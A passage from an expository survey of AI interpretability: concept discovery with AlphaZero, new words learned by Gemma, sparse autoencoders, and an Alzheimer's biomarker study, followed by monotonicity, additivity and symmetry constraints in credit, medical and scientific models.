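Everyone improved, and the combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores went up on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Without the change to Black's pawns, White would be losing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly, but concede that it isn't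 clear exactly what its puzzles have in common.

The reported standard error of 0.12 is too small. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with scores rising on eight concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Results that vary this much have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. That is still unlikely to be luck if the concepts are independent of each other, although one player contributed 5 of the 11 extra puzzles.

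The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might start looking for quiet, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but suspect that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. Without that comparison, the study shows that four elite players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its moves, but not that the concept vectors were responsible. Players have learned from computer moves for years without looking inside the programs. Here the vectors only selected and grouped the puzzles, so the case for interpretability depends on whether the grouping helped them learn.

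### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for concepts like those the grandmasters learned, which they had no word for. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. A new word lets people refer to a machine's concept before they fully understand it and combine it with words they already have. It also discourages them from assuming that the concept matches a human one. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, and Hewitt and colleagues would rather label its concept *sentiment*ₘ, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways still to be found.

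One objection is that people could describe any concept in existing words if they used enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider it impractical, because people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would never arrive at "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it concedes much of the claim in the paper's title. Some people expect human and machine concepts to converge as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues think superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. They also doubt that a complete map of a network's circuits would be enough to understand it, since biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and still do not understand the worm.

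Their method adds a new word *w* to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model from Google, and trains only its embedding:

$$\min_{E_w}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt containing the new word, *y*_c is the response the model should prefer, and *y*_r is the one it should reject. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

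In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on the test instructions when asked in plain English, but often did with the new word. In the second experiment, Gemma learned a word for variety, which the researchers tested with a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer of them.

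Length and variety are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. In a third experiment, they tried to learn a concept from the model instead. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained a word to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" this word, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma gave the first an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. The word therefore carries some of Gemma's idea of a good answer, but the difference is modest, and the researchers had decided in advance which concept to look for.

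In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers ask the model itself what a new word means. In an informal test, they trained a word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". They tested whether putting "lack" into prompts influenced the answers, and call it a "machine-only synonym", a word that has a causal effect on the model but makes little sense to people. If models use ordinary words in ways that people don't, a feature labelled with an ordinary word may still represent a concept that people don't recognize.

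### Unknown to the researcher or unknown to everyone

Hewitt and colleagues still had to choose each concept before training a word for it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this step, but two large evaluations had raised doubts about their usefulness. One covered 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In the other, prompting a language model worked better than using a sparse autoencoder, both for detecting concepts and for steering the model towards them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

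Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that the researcher supplies the concept in all these tasks. A sparse autoencoder has no natural advantage in them, because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. They argue that sparse autoencoders are much more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Simpler methods cannot easily produce a list of candidate concepts.

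This division of labour is sensible, but "unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, even if nobody knew that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues also define a concept by its description in ordinary language, usually written by a language model. Their argument supports searching for unexpected links between familiar concepts, but it gives little reason to expect success with *M* − *H*, where there may be no description to write.

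### Hiding concepts and finding them again

Undiscovered concepts can't be checked against known answers. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) therefore hid known concepts and tested whether a sparse autoencoder would recover them from DINOv3, an image model.

The first tests used everyday photographs. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if a feature ranks every image patch showing the object above every patch that doesn't. A basic sparse autoencoder had a feature scoring at least 0.3 for 26% of object types, compared with 8% for principal component analysis, a standard older method. An improved autoencoder reached 58%. After training on 56,300 pictures of fish, the improved version reached the same threshold for seven of ten body parts. It did much better on parts that cover many patches than on rare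 ones.

The autoencoder never saw the labels, but the researchers used them afterwards to pick the best feature for each body part. Someone looking for a new concept could not do that. Their test on butterflies was more realistic. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. The researchers ranked features using only the species names:

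$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

where the AUC measures how well the feature's strength separates images of the two species. They did this for three pairs of lookalike subspecies, and a butterfly specialist on the team examined the top five features for each pair.

In all three pairs, the highest-ranked feature matched a known distinguishing trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. Three to five of the top five features in each pair matched such traits. One feature also revealed a labelling error in the collection, because the supposed *melpomene* image with the strongest response was actually an *erato*.

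Up to two of the five features for a pair matched no known trait. These could be new traits, or they could reflect lighting or how collectors mounted the specimens, and someone would have to re-examine the butterflies to find out. Beattie and colleagues say clearly that they tested a method and did not make a discovery. Their test is also probably easier than finding unknown traits, since biologists will have found the common and conspicuous traits first. The rare traits that remain are the kind the autoencoder recovered worst on fish.

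### Testing a concept without a name

An annotation rate can't help assess an unnamed feature, because there is no existing entry for the feature to match. One alternative is to retrain the autoencoder and check whether the feature appears again.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm matched features one-to-one between the two autoencoders, making the matches as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia with 160 million parameters, and 30% in Llama 3 with 8 billion. Even with nine autoencoders for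 the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one of them.

The unshared features were harder to name on average, but many still had good names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its name scored 0.865 out of 1, even though its closest match in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated. A single run therefore misses many features that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than the true list of features. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on total feature strength shared more of their features, so the result depends on the design.

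In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They suppose that activations really are sums of a few "atomic" features drawn from a very large set. A person with a tiny vocabulary who always saw a tree beside a pavement might coin "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own. Separate words are more efficient, and the same pressure should push different autoencoders towards the same atoms. Under their assumptions, a well-trained dictionary of *m* features recovers atom *i* whenever

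$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where *p* is how often an atom is active, the atoms are ranked from most to least common, and *C* is a constant. Common atoms should therefore appear in every dictionary, and rarer ones only as dictionaries grow.

They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. These tests varied the dictionary's size and training data but not its random start, so they do not contradict Paulo and Belrose. In both studies, common features tended to recur more reliably than rare ones.

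That is a problem for discovery, because an unknown concept is more likely to be rare. A rare feature may be real even if it fails to reappear. If it does reappear, it reflects a pattern in the activations, but the network might not use that pattern, and the pattern might have existed before training.

Intervention can show whether the network uses a concept, as it did for the unnamed direction in PolarBERT, but not whether the concept is true of the world.

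Teaching a concept doesn't require a name for it either, and it shows that the concept is useful to something other than the network it came from. Teaching works best when the teacher is known to be better than the pupil. AlphaZero's moves are a reliable guide for a grandmaster, but a biologist who learned to predict Geneformer's output might only be learning its mistakes, and would need new data to find out.

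### A possible biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

The strongest candidate for a discovery that holds up on new data comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, which built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of human DNA. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes their study of a classifier that uses Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

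Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on it. Using probes, the researchers found that Pleiades represented both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

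To test this without the network, they built a simple statistical model from measurements that people can compute directly. Seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group, and tested the model on 25 people from another study. They repeated the procedure with methylation and with estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

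| Measurements used | AUC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length predicted Alzheimer's disease better than chance in samples from a different study that were not used to train the model. This is evidence from outside the network, which the chess and butterfly results lack. But the interval for fragment length starts just above 0.5 and overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation, so the data do not clearly show that length is the better signal. The final model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. This may mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that failed to work on another dataset would get the same score.

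This result rests on 25 people, so it is premature to call it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, as Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page does. Goodfire's research article more cautiously calls the work an early proof of concept. It reports that validation in larger groups is under way and warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

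Biologists also already had the concept of fragment length. They knew that certain lengths reflect how DNA wraps around proteins, and cancer researchers use fragment lengths for early detection. The possible discovery is the link to Alzheimer's, which makes fragment length "unknown" in the modest sense that Peng, Movva and colleagues intend. Researchers could have tested that link without examining a network's internals, but they had many other signals to choose from. Goodfire describes the benefit as triage, because the network's features helped researchers choose what to test first and a biologist could understand the answer immediately.

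## How monotonicity and additivity are built into a model

The researchers described so far tried to work out what a finished network had learned. A developer can instead restrict what a model is able to learn. A lender might decide before training that an extra missed payment must never improve an applicant's score, and then use a training method that guarantees the model follows this rule. Nobody has to find a feature for missed payments inside the model to rely on the rule.

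The two structural constraints most relevant to lending are monotonicity and additivity. A model *f* is monotone increasing in an input variable *x* if

$$f(x, r) \le f(x', r) \quad \text{whenever } x \le x'$$

where *r* stands for all the applicant's other input variables. A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality. The comparison is always between two versions of the same application that differ only in *x*.

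An additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of default and β is a constant. The left-hand side, the log-odds, can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. If β is −3, two missed payments add 1.5, and a low income adds 0.5, then the log-odds are −1 and the probability of default is 27%. Neither monotonicity nor additivity implies the other.

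### Monotone trees

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether they have missed more than one payment. Everyone in the same final group, or leaf, gets the same value. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. If every tree is monotone in a variable in the same direction, their sum is too, so the software only has to enforce monotonicity in each tree.

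XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of documentation for a widely used boosting library, explains how users set the rule. They mark each variable +1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint. Suppose predicted risk must rise with missed payments. As a tree grows, the software then does the following:

1. It considers a split, such as "more than one missed payment", and calculates a value for each side. If the side with fewer missed payments would get the higher value, it rejects the split.
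2. If the values are in the right order, say 0.1 and 0.5, it makes the split and takes their midpoint, 0.3.
3. It caps all later leaves on the side with fewer missed payments at 0.3, and requires all later leaves on the other side to be at least 0.3.
4. When it splits a group on an unconstrained variable, such as occupation, both new groups inherit the bounds.

scikit-learn's *grower.py*, the source code of another library, contains this midpoint rule. It also scales down the leaf values only after the whole tree is finished, because scaling one leaf before its neighbour would put the midpoint in the wrong place.

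Checking each split alone would not be enough. Without the bounds, a later split on occupation could give builders with few missed payments a value of 0.7 while builders with many stayed at 0.5. A builder could then lower the predicted risk by missing more payments. The bounds prevent this. Two versions of an application that differ only in missed payments follow the same path until a question about missed payments separates them. After that, the version with fewer missed payments can only reach values up to the midpoint, and the other can only reach values from the midpoint upwards. This holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data.

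The midpoint cap is stricter than it needs to be. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) give an example where a split produces values of 0.3 and 0.6, so the lower side is capped at 0.45, although some cases there have a true value of 0.7. The higher side then splits into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. A looser method caps the lower side at the smaller of these values, so those cases get 0.5. A slower method caps them at 0.8, the only leaf they need to stay below, and gives them the correct 0.7. On census data, the paper's best method, which also discourages constrained splits near the top of a tree, reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and about 0.1% later.

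Developers can also make a tree monotonic after it has grown by adjusting its leaf values, as *Prediction Rule Reshaping* (2018) proposes. In the paper's example, a split has three leaves on each side, and only six of the nine pairs of leaves need to be in order. A simpler version of the method orders all nine pairs, which restricts the tree more than necessary.

All these methods enforce the rule whether or not it is true. In XGBoost's own example, the data follow a rising line with a real wave added to it, and the constrained model fits the rise but not the wave.

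### Monotone neural networks

A neural network has no splits to reject, so developers control its weights or its slopes instead. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, controls the signs of the weights. In FICO's *Trusted AI*, every node has a polarity of +1 or −1, or 0 if it is unconstrained. A weight between two nodes must be positive if their polarities match and negative if they differ. For example, the ratio of payments to balance feeds into a hidden node with a weight of −2.2, and that node feeds into the credit score with a weight of −1.7. A higher ratio lowers the node's value, which raises the score. If the product of weights along every path from an input to the score is positive, and no node's output falls as its input rises, then raising that input cannot lower the score, whatever the other inputs are.

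This guarantee is simple to check, but the rule excludes many networks that would be acceptable. The strictest version allows no negative weights at all. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that a ReLU network of this kind can only produce curves that get steeper or stay equally steep. It cannot represent a risk that jumps with the first missed payment and then levels off. Pairs of negative weights like FICO's can produce that shape, but the sign rule still rejects networks such as

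$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

for *x* between 0 and 3. The path through the second neuron is negative. But whenever that neuron is active, the first one is too, so the slope is 2 below *x* = 1 and 1 above it. The function always rises.

A penalty is more flexible. The developer leaves the weights free but adds a cost for every downward slope in a constrained variable:

$$\min_f\; \mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2\Big]$$

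where 𝓛 is the usual training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues estimate the average from 1,024 random points at each training step. A penalty alone gives no guarantee for every input, because a violation can lie between the points.

The researchers found a monotonicity violation in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, to predict who would reoffend. The network had 13 input variables, and its output was supposed to rise with four of them, including the number of earlier convictions. For one defendant, the researchers plotted the prediction as each of the four changed, and all four plots looked right. A search then found another version of the same defendant with a higher predicted risk, even though none of the four values was higher. The plots didn't show the violation because each one changed only a single variable.

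Certification closes this gap by calculating the smallest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs:

$$U = \min_{x,\,j}\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

If *U* is zero or more, the network is monotone throughout that range. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the slope at any point is the sum of the contributions from the neurons that are on. A standard optimisation program can therefore find the minimum slope by searching the combinations of on and off that some input could produce. For the two-neuron function above, it would discard the case where only the second neuron is on and find a minimum slope of 1.

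Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty for violating monotonicity, then try to certify that it is monotone. If that fails, they multiply the penalty by ten and retrain. One of their certified networks had 42,972 negative paths out of 100,000, so checking signs alone would have rejected it. Certification took less than four seconds with 100 neurons in the first layer, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 on-or-off choices. For deeper networks, they certify two layers at a time. This method can reject a network that is monotone as a whole, but it never certifies one that isn't.

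The result is more complete than the certificates for language models in earlier sections, which cover only small neighbourhoods of inputs. It holds only within the stated range, so it does not cover an applicant whose income is above the maximum. The credit bureau Equifax combines two of the approaches. According to its *Explainable AI in Practice*, it uses a penalty to remove negative paths during training, and once none are left, the signs alone guarantee monotonicity. Research continues on networks that are easier to verify, for example in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026).

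### From direction to readability

A monotone model can still be impossible to interpret, because the constraint fixes the direction of a variable's effect but not its size. A missed payment might add one point of risk for one applicant and twenty for another, depending on an interaction among thirty other variables that nobody can describe. In the traditional scorecards that Equifax uses for comparison, moving from one band of a variable to the next adds the same number of points for every applicant.

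A monotonicity constraint allows a feature to have no effect, since a flat curve never falls. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, constrained a model of credit card defaults in Taiwan so that paying later could not reduce the predicted risk. The curve for the most recent month rose until payment was two months late and then stayed almost flat. This satisfied the constraint, but Chen and Ye were sure it was wrong.

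An additive model has no hidden interactions. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) credits Hastie and Tibshirani with introducing generalised additive models, which extend linear models by replacing each straight line with a curve. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains that software usually divides each variable into bins, so a curve becomes a series of steps with one number for each bin. A model with 20 variables and ten bins for each consists of 200 numbers and a constant. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) stresses that plots of the curves describe exactly how the model calculates its predictions. A SHAP attribution, by contrast, is a separate calculation made after training.

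The main types differ in how they learn the curves. Early versions used splines, which are smooth curves made from joined pieces. An explainable boosting machine uses boosted trees, but each tree may use only one variable. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes how training cycles through the variables, fitting each new tree to the error that remains. The sum of all the trees for one variable is its curve. Ordinary boosting would choose the most useful variable at each step and might never use a weaker one that is correlated with it.

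A neural additive model trains a separate small network for each variable and adds up their outputs. Each network has a single input, so a plot shows everything it does and nobody needs to interpret its neurons. Chen and Ye found that two hidden neurons per variable were enough for their credit data.

Some additive models also include terms for pairs of variables, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). People can still inspect these as heat maps, which are harder to read than curves. A term for five variables would have no simple plot.

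### The asthma effect

A readable curve can still have the wrong direction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known case. A 1990s project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

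The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment reduced their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them that treatment. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned.

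Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same data, and it also treated asthma as protective. But the effect was a separate term that a doctor could see and then correct or remove. A monotonicity constraint that kept asthma from lowering the predicted risk would have prevented the error, but only if someone had thought to add it beforehand. Additivity is therefore more useful for finding mistakes that nobody expected.

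Recognizing the asthma effect as a problem also required knowing that asthma is dangerous, because nothing in the curve itself looks wrong. If the same effect had belonged to an unfamiliar blood marker, a doctor might have accepted it as a discovery.

### Equally accurate, different curves

Even a correctly read additive model can misrepresent the data. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the best four were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could differ greatly. On COMPAS, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a version of the explainable boosting machine that always picked the most useful variable showed practically none. Another method showed no effect of a defendant's time in custody on risk, while the spline model showed risk rising steeply with it.

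Correlated variables are one reason that additive models with similar predictions can have different curves. If two variables always have the same value, the sums 2*x*₁, 2*x*₂ and 5*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ give identical predictions from different curves. Requiring the prediction never to decrease as either variable increases would exclude the last sum but allow the other two. With real variables, which are only partly correlated, the choice of curves depends largely on the training method. A model that shows no effect of race may therefore have picked up the same information from a variable such as postcode. Chang and colleagues prefer methods that spread the effect over all relevant variables, because someone looking for bias is then more likely to see it.

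The shape of the curves also depends on the method. In records from intensive care units, the tree-based models showed a sudden drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygen was exactly 332. Doctors seldom took this measurement in healthier patients, and somebody had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The spline model hid this problem by smoothing out the drop. But when the researchers generated artificial data from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based models still drew sudden jumps. A jump could therefore come from the patients, the record-keeping or the algorithm, and the plot alone isn't enough to tell which.

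### When one late payment should count more than another

Separate monotonicity constraints do not control the relative weight of two variables. Many lenders would want a recent missed payment to count at least as much as an older one, but a model could obey an increasing constraint on each and still give more weight to the older one. Chen and Ye therefore added a pairwise constraint. If *f* takes the number of recent missed payments first and the number of older ones second, the constraint is

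$$f(a,\; a+c,\; r) \le f(a+c,\; a,\; r) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

If an applicant has *a* recent and *a* older missed payments, adding *c* recent ones must raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding *c* older ones.

Chen and Ye show why the equal starting point matters with the example of credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for a loan. An applicant with five recent inquiries and no older ones is not clearly riskier than one with two recent and three older, because the fifth recent inquiry may add little information.

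For some pairs, the order should hold from any starting point. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this strong pairwise monotonicity, and the earlier version weak. They apply the strong form to how late a payment was, since being 90 days late should always count for more than being 30 days late:

$$f(b,\; a+c,\; r) \le f(b+c,\; a,\; r) \quad \text{for all } a,\, b \text{ and } c > 0$$

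The weak form fits easily into an additive model, because the curve for the more serious variable only has to be at least as steep as the curve for the less serious one at each count. The strong form requires the flattest part of the more serious variable's curve to be at least as steep as the steepest part of the other curve. If the more serious variable's curve is flat anywhere, the other curve must be flat everywhere, which means the model ignores the less serious variable.

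The problem appeared in an additive network that Chen and Ye trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset with the weak constraints. It gave late payments these values:

| How late | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment of each kind gets 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the borrower had waited another month to make the least late payment, there would be two payments in the middle row and none in the top row, and the score would improve to 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. Each curve looks sensible, so someone who checked them one by one could easily miss this.

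Chen and Ye replaced the three curves with one joint function of all three counts. The same two borrowers then get 3.1 and 3.2, in the right order. But the reader has to consult a table of combinations instead of three curves, so full additivity and strong pairwise monotonicity can conflict.

Penalties at a grid of points enforce the order, but this method cannot yet certify that the order holds. If the counts of late payments are small, a lender could check every combination.

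### Rudin's argument and its critics

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), which urges developers to use readable models whenever a decision has serious consequences. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with a credit model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

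Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful input variables. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, notes that Rudin and colleagues reviewed several cases in which additive and rule-based models matched or beat black boxes after researchers used expert knowledge well. How far this holds in lending has to be measured.

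In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton argued that interpretability covers several distinct properties, and that a large linear model or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. People also need different things from a model. A regulator may want proof that a higher income never counts against an applicant, while a developer may want to know why the model fails on the self-employed.

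Lipton's objection is a good reason to name the exact property a model has instead of calling it interpretable, but it does not weaken Rudin's point about unfaithful explanations. Chang and colleagues' results raise a different difficulty, since faithful readings of two equally accurate additive models may conflict. A lender can still explain exactly how its own model reached a decision, but should be careful about presenting the model's curves as facts about borrowers.

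Rudin mainly criticized post hoc explanations such as SHAP, but her argument applies to mechanistic interpretability too, because its explanations also leave out part of the network. Her alternative, using a readable model instead, is only possible where such a model performs well enough. A lender with twenty named variables can build an additive model, but no existing additive model writes text as well as a large language model.

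### The knowledge that a constraint needs

Constrained models still need human concepts, but at the beginning of the process instead of the end. Before training starts, someone has to know what each variable means and whether the model's output should rise or fall as that variable increases.

Koklev chose the directions of monotonic constraints for five credit datasets from economic reasoning and earlier research, then checked them against the training data. A higher ratio of debt to income had to increase the predicted risk, and a higher credit score had to reduce it. Koklev left variables unconstrained if the evidence was mixed or if they were categories with no natural order. Koklev constrained 41 of 64 variables in a dataset on Polish company bankruptcies, but only 4 of 20 in a German consumer credit dataset.

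Even a named column can be hard to constrain. In the Taiwanese data, the repayment column uses 1 to 9 for months of delay, but −2 means the customer did not use the card, −1 means they paid in full, and 0 means they carried a balance over. Chen and Ye were unsure how −2, −1 and 0 should compare, so they left them out of their analysis of the pattern. A monotonicity constraint on the whole column would still put them in numerical order.

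Equifax found that default rates in its British data were lowest when people used about 10% of their card limit, and higher on both sides. No single direction is right for such a variable, so the company splits it in two:

$$u_{\text{lower}} = \min(u, 10), \qquad u_{\text{higher}} = \max(u, 10)$$

If risk falls as a variable rises to 10 and then increases beyond that point, the variable can be split at 10 into two, each with a monotonic effect. Missing values need similar care. For the number of recent credit searches, one missing-value code means there were no searches, so Equifax replaces it with zero. Another means the only searches were of other kinds, such as debt collection, and replacing that code with zero would hide a warning sign.

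Data cannot always settle the direction of a constraint. In the Taiwanese data, the default rate rose until payment was three months late, then fell at four months. Chen and Ye suggest that debt collectors may have recovered some of the money, or that the riskiest customers were missing from the sample, but the dataset lacks the information to test either idea. Chance can also reverse a pattern. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, simulated data from a curve that always rises but gradually levels off, with 10,000 observations in each run. The averages for the values 0 to 4 were in the wrong order in 0.7% of 1,000 runs with the least noise, and in 24.9% with the most. In cases like these, a correct constraint keeps the model from learning a pattern that exists only in the sample.

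Some constraints express a policy rather than a belief about risk. Chen and Zhang argue that recent missed payments should count for more than old ones, even if the data suggest the opposite, because people should have a chance to recover from past mistakes. A lender may agree, but no test on borrowers' records could show that the rule is correct. A program can certify that a model follows a rule even if the rule is that predicted risk must fall with every missed payment.

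Software can choose the direction of each constraint from the data. *Monotonicity Constraints*, part of the documentation for H2O.ai's Driverless AI, describes a system that gives each variable a positive, negative or no constraint according to its correlation with the outcome. This stops the constrained curves from changing direction, but the chosen direction can be wrong if the correlation is misleading. On the pneumonia records, where asthma was correlated with survival, such a system could have produced a model guaranteed to apply the dangerous rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

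## Structural constraints in scientific models

A lender who requires predicted risk to rise with missed payments relies on a belief about borrowers that could be wrong. Scientists can sometimes build more certain facts into their models. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and water is conserved when vapour leaves the air. Other scientific constraints rest on weaker knowledge, such as incomplete maps of which genes work together.

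### Symmetry

A function *f* is equivariant under a group of transformations, such as rotations, if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation *g* and every input *x*. In other words, rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. If the output should not change at all, the function is invariant.

Some networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Suppose an atom at (1, 0, 0) feels a force of (2, 0, 0), which pulls it away from the centre. After the molecule makes a quarter turn, the atom is at (0, 1, 0) and the force on it must be (0, 2, 0), while the energy must stay the same. An ordinary network may predict a slightly different energy because its input coordinates have changed.

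One way to prevent this is to give the network only the distances and angles between atoms, which do not change when the molecule turns. The predicted energy *e* is then invariant, and the force on atom *i* follows from how the energy changes with the atom's position:

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}$$

Forces calculated this way always turn with the molecule. Other networks pass vectors between layers and combine them only through operations whose outputs rotate with their inputs, such as adding two vectors or multiplying one by a number that depends on distances. Both designs are equivariant whatever their weights, so nobody has to check for this property after training.

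Calculating forces from an energy also prevents a simulated atom from gaining energy by moving around a closed loop. Many networks predict forces directly because it is faster, but Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that this can make simulations unstable.

An alternative to built-in symmetry is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network trains on randomly rotated copies of the data and learns the symmetry only approximately. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on simulated solid objects that fall and collide. With the same amount of training computation, the equivariant network needed less data than an ordinary transformer, but the transformer matched it when trained with augmentation for enough passes over the data. When data were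 practically unlimited, the equivariant network had a lower error at every amount of computation tested.

That comparison counts theoretical arithmetic operations, but two networks with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. The researchers also had to supply the direction of gravity as an input and rotate it along with the objects, because a box falls in a particular direction even though the laws of physics favor none. Even an exact symmetry therefore requires a complete description of the situation.

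### AlphaFold 3 and symmetry at scale

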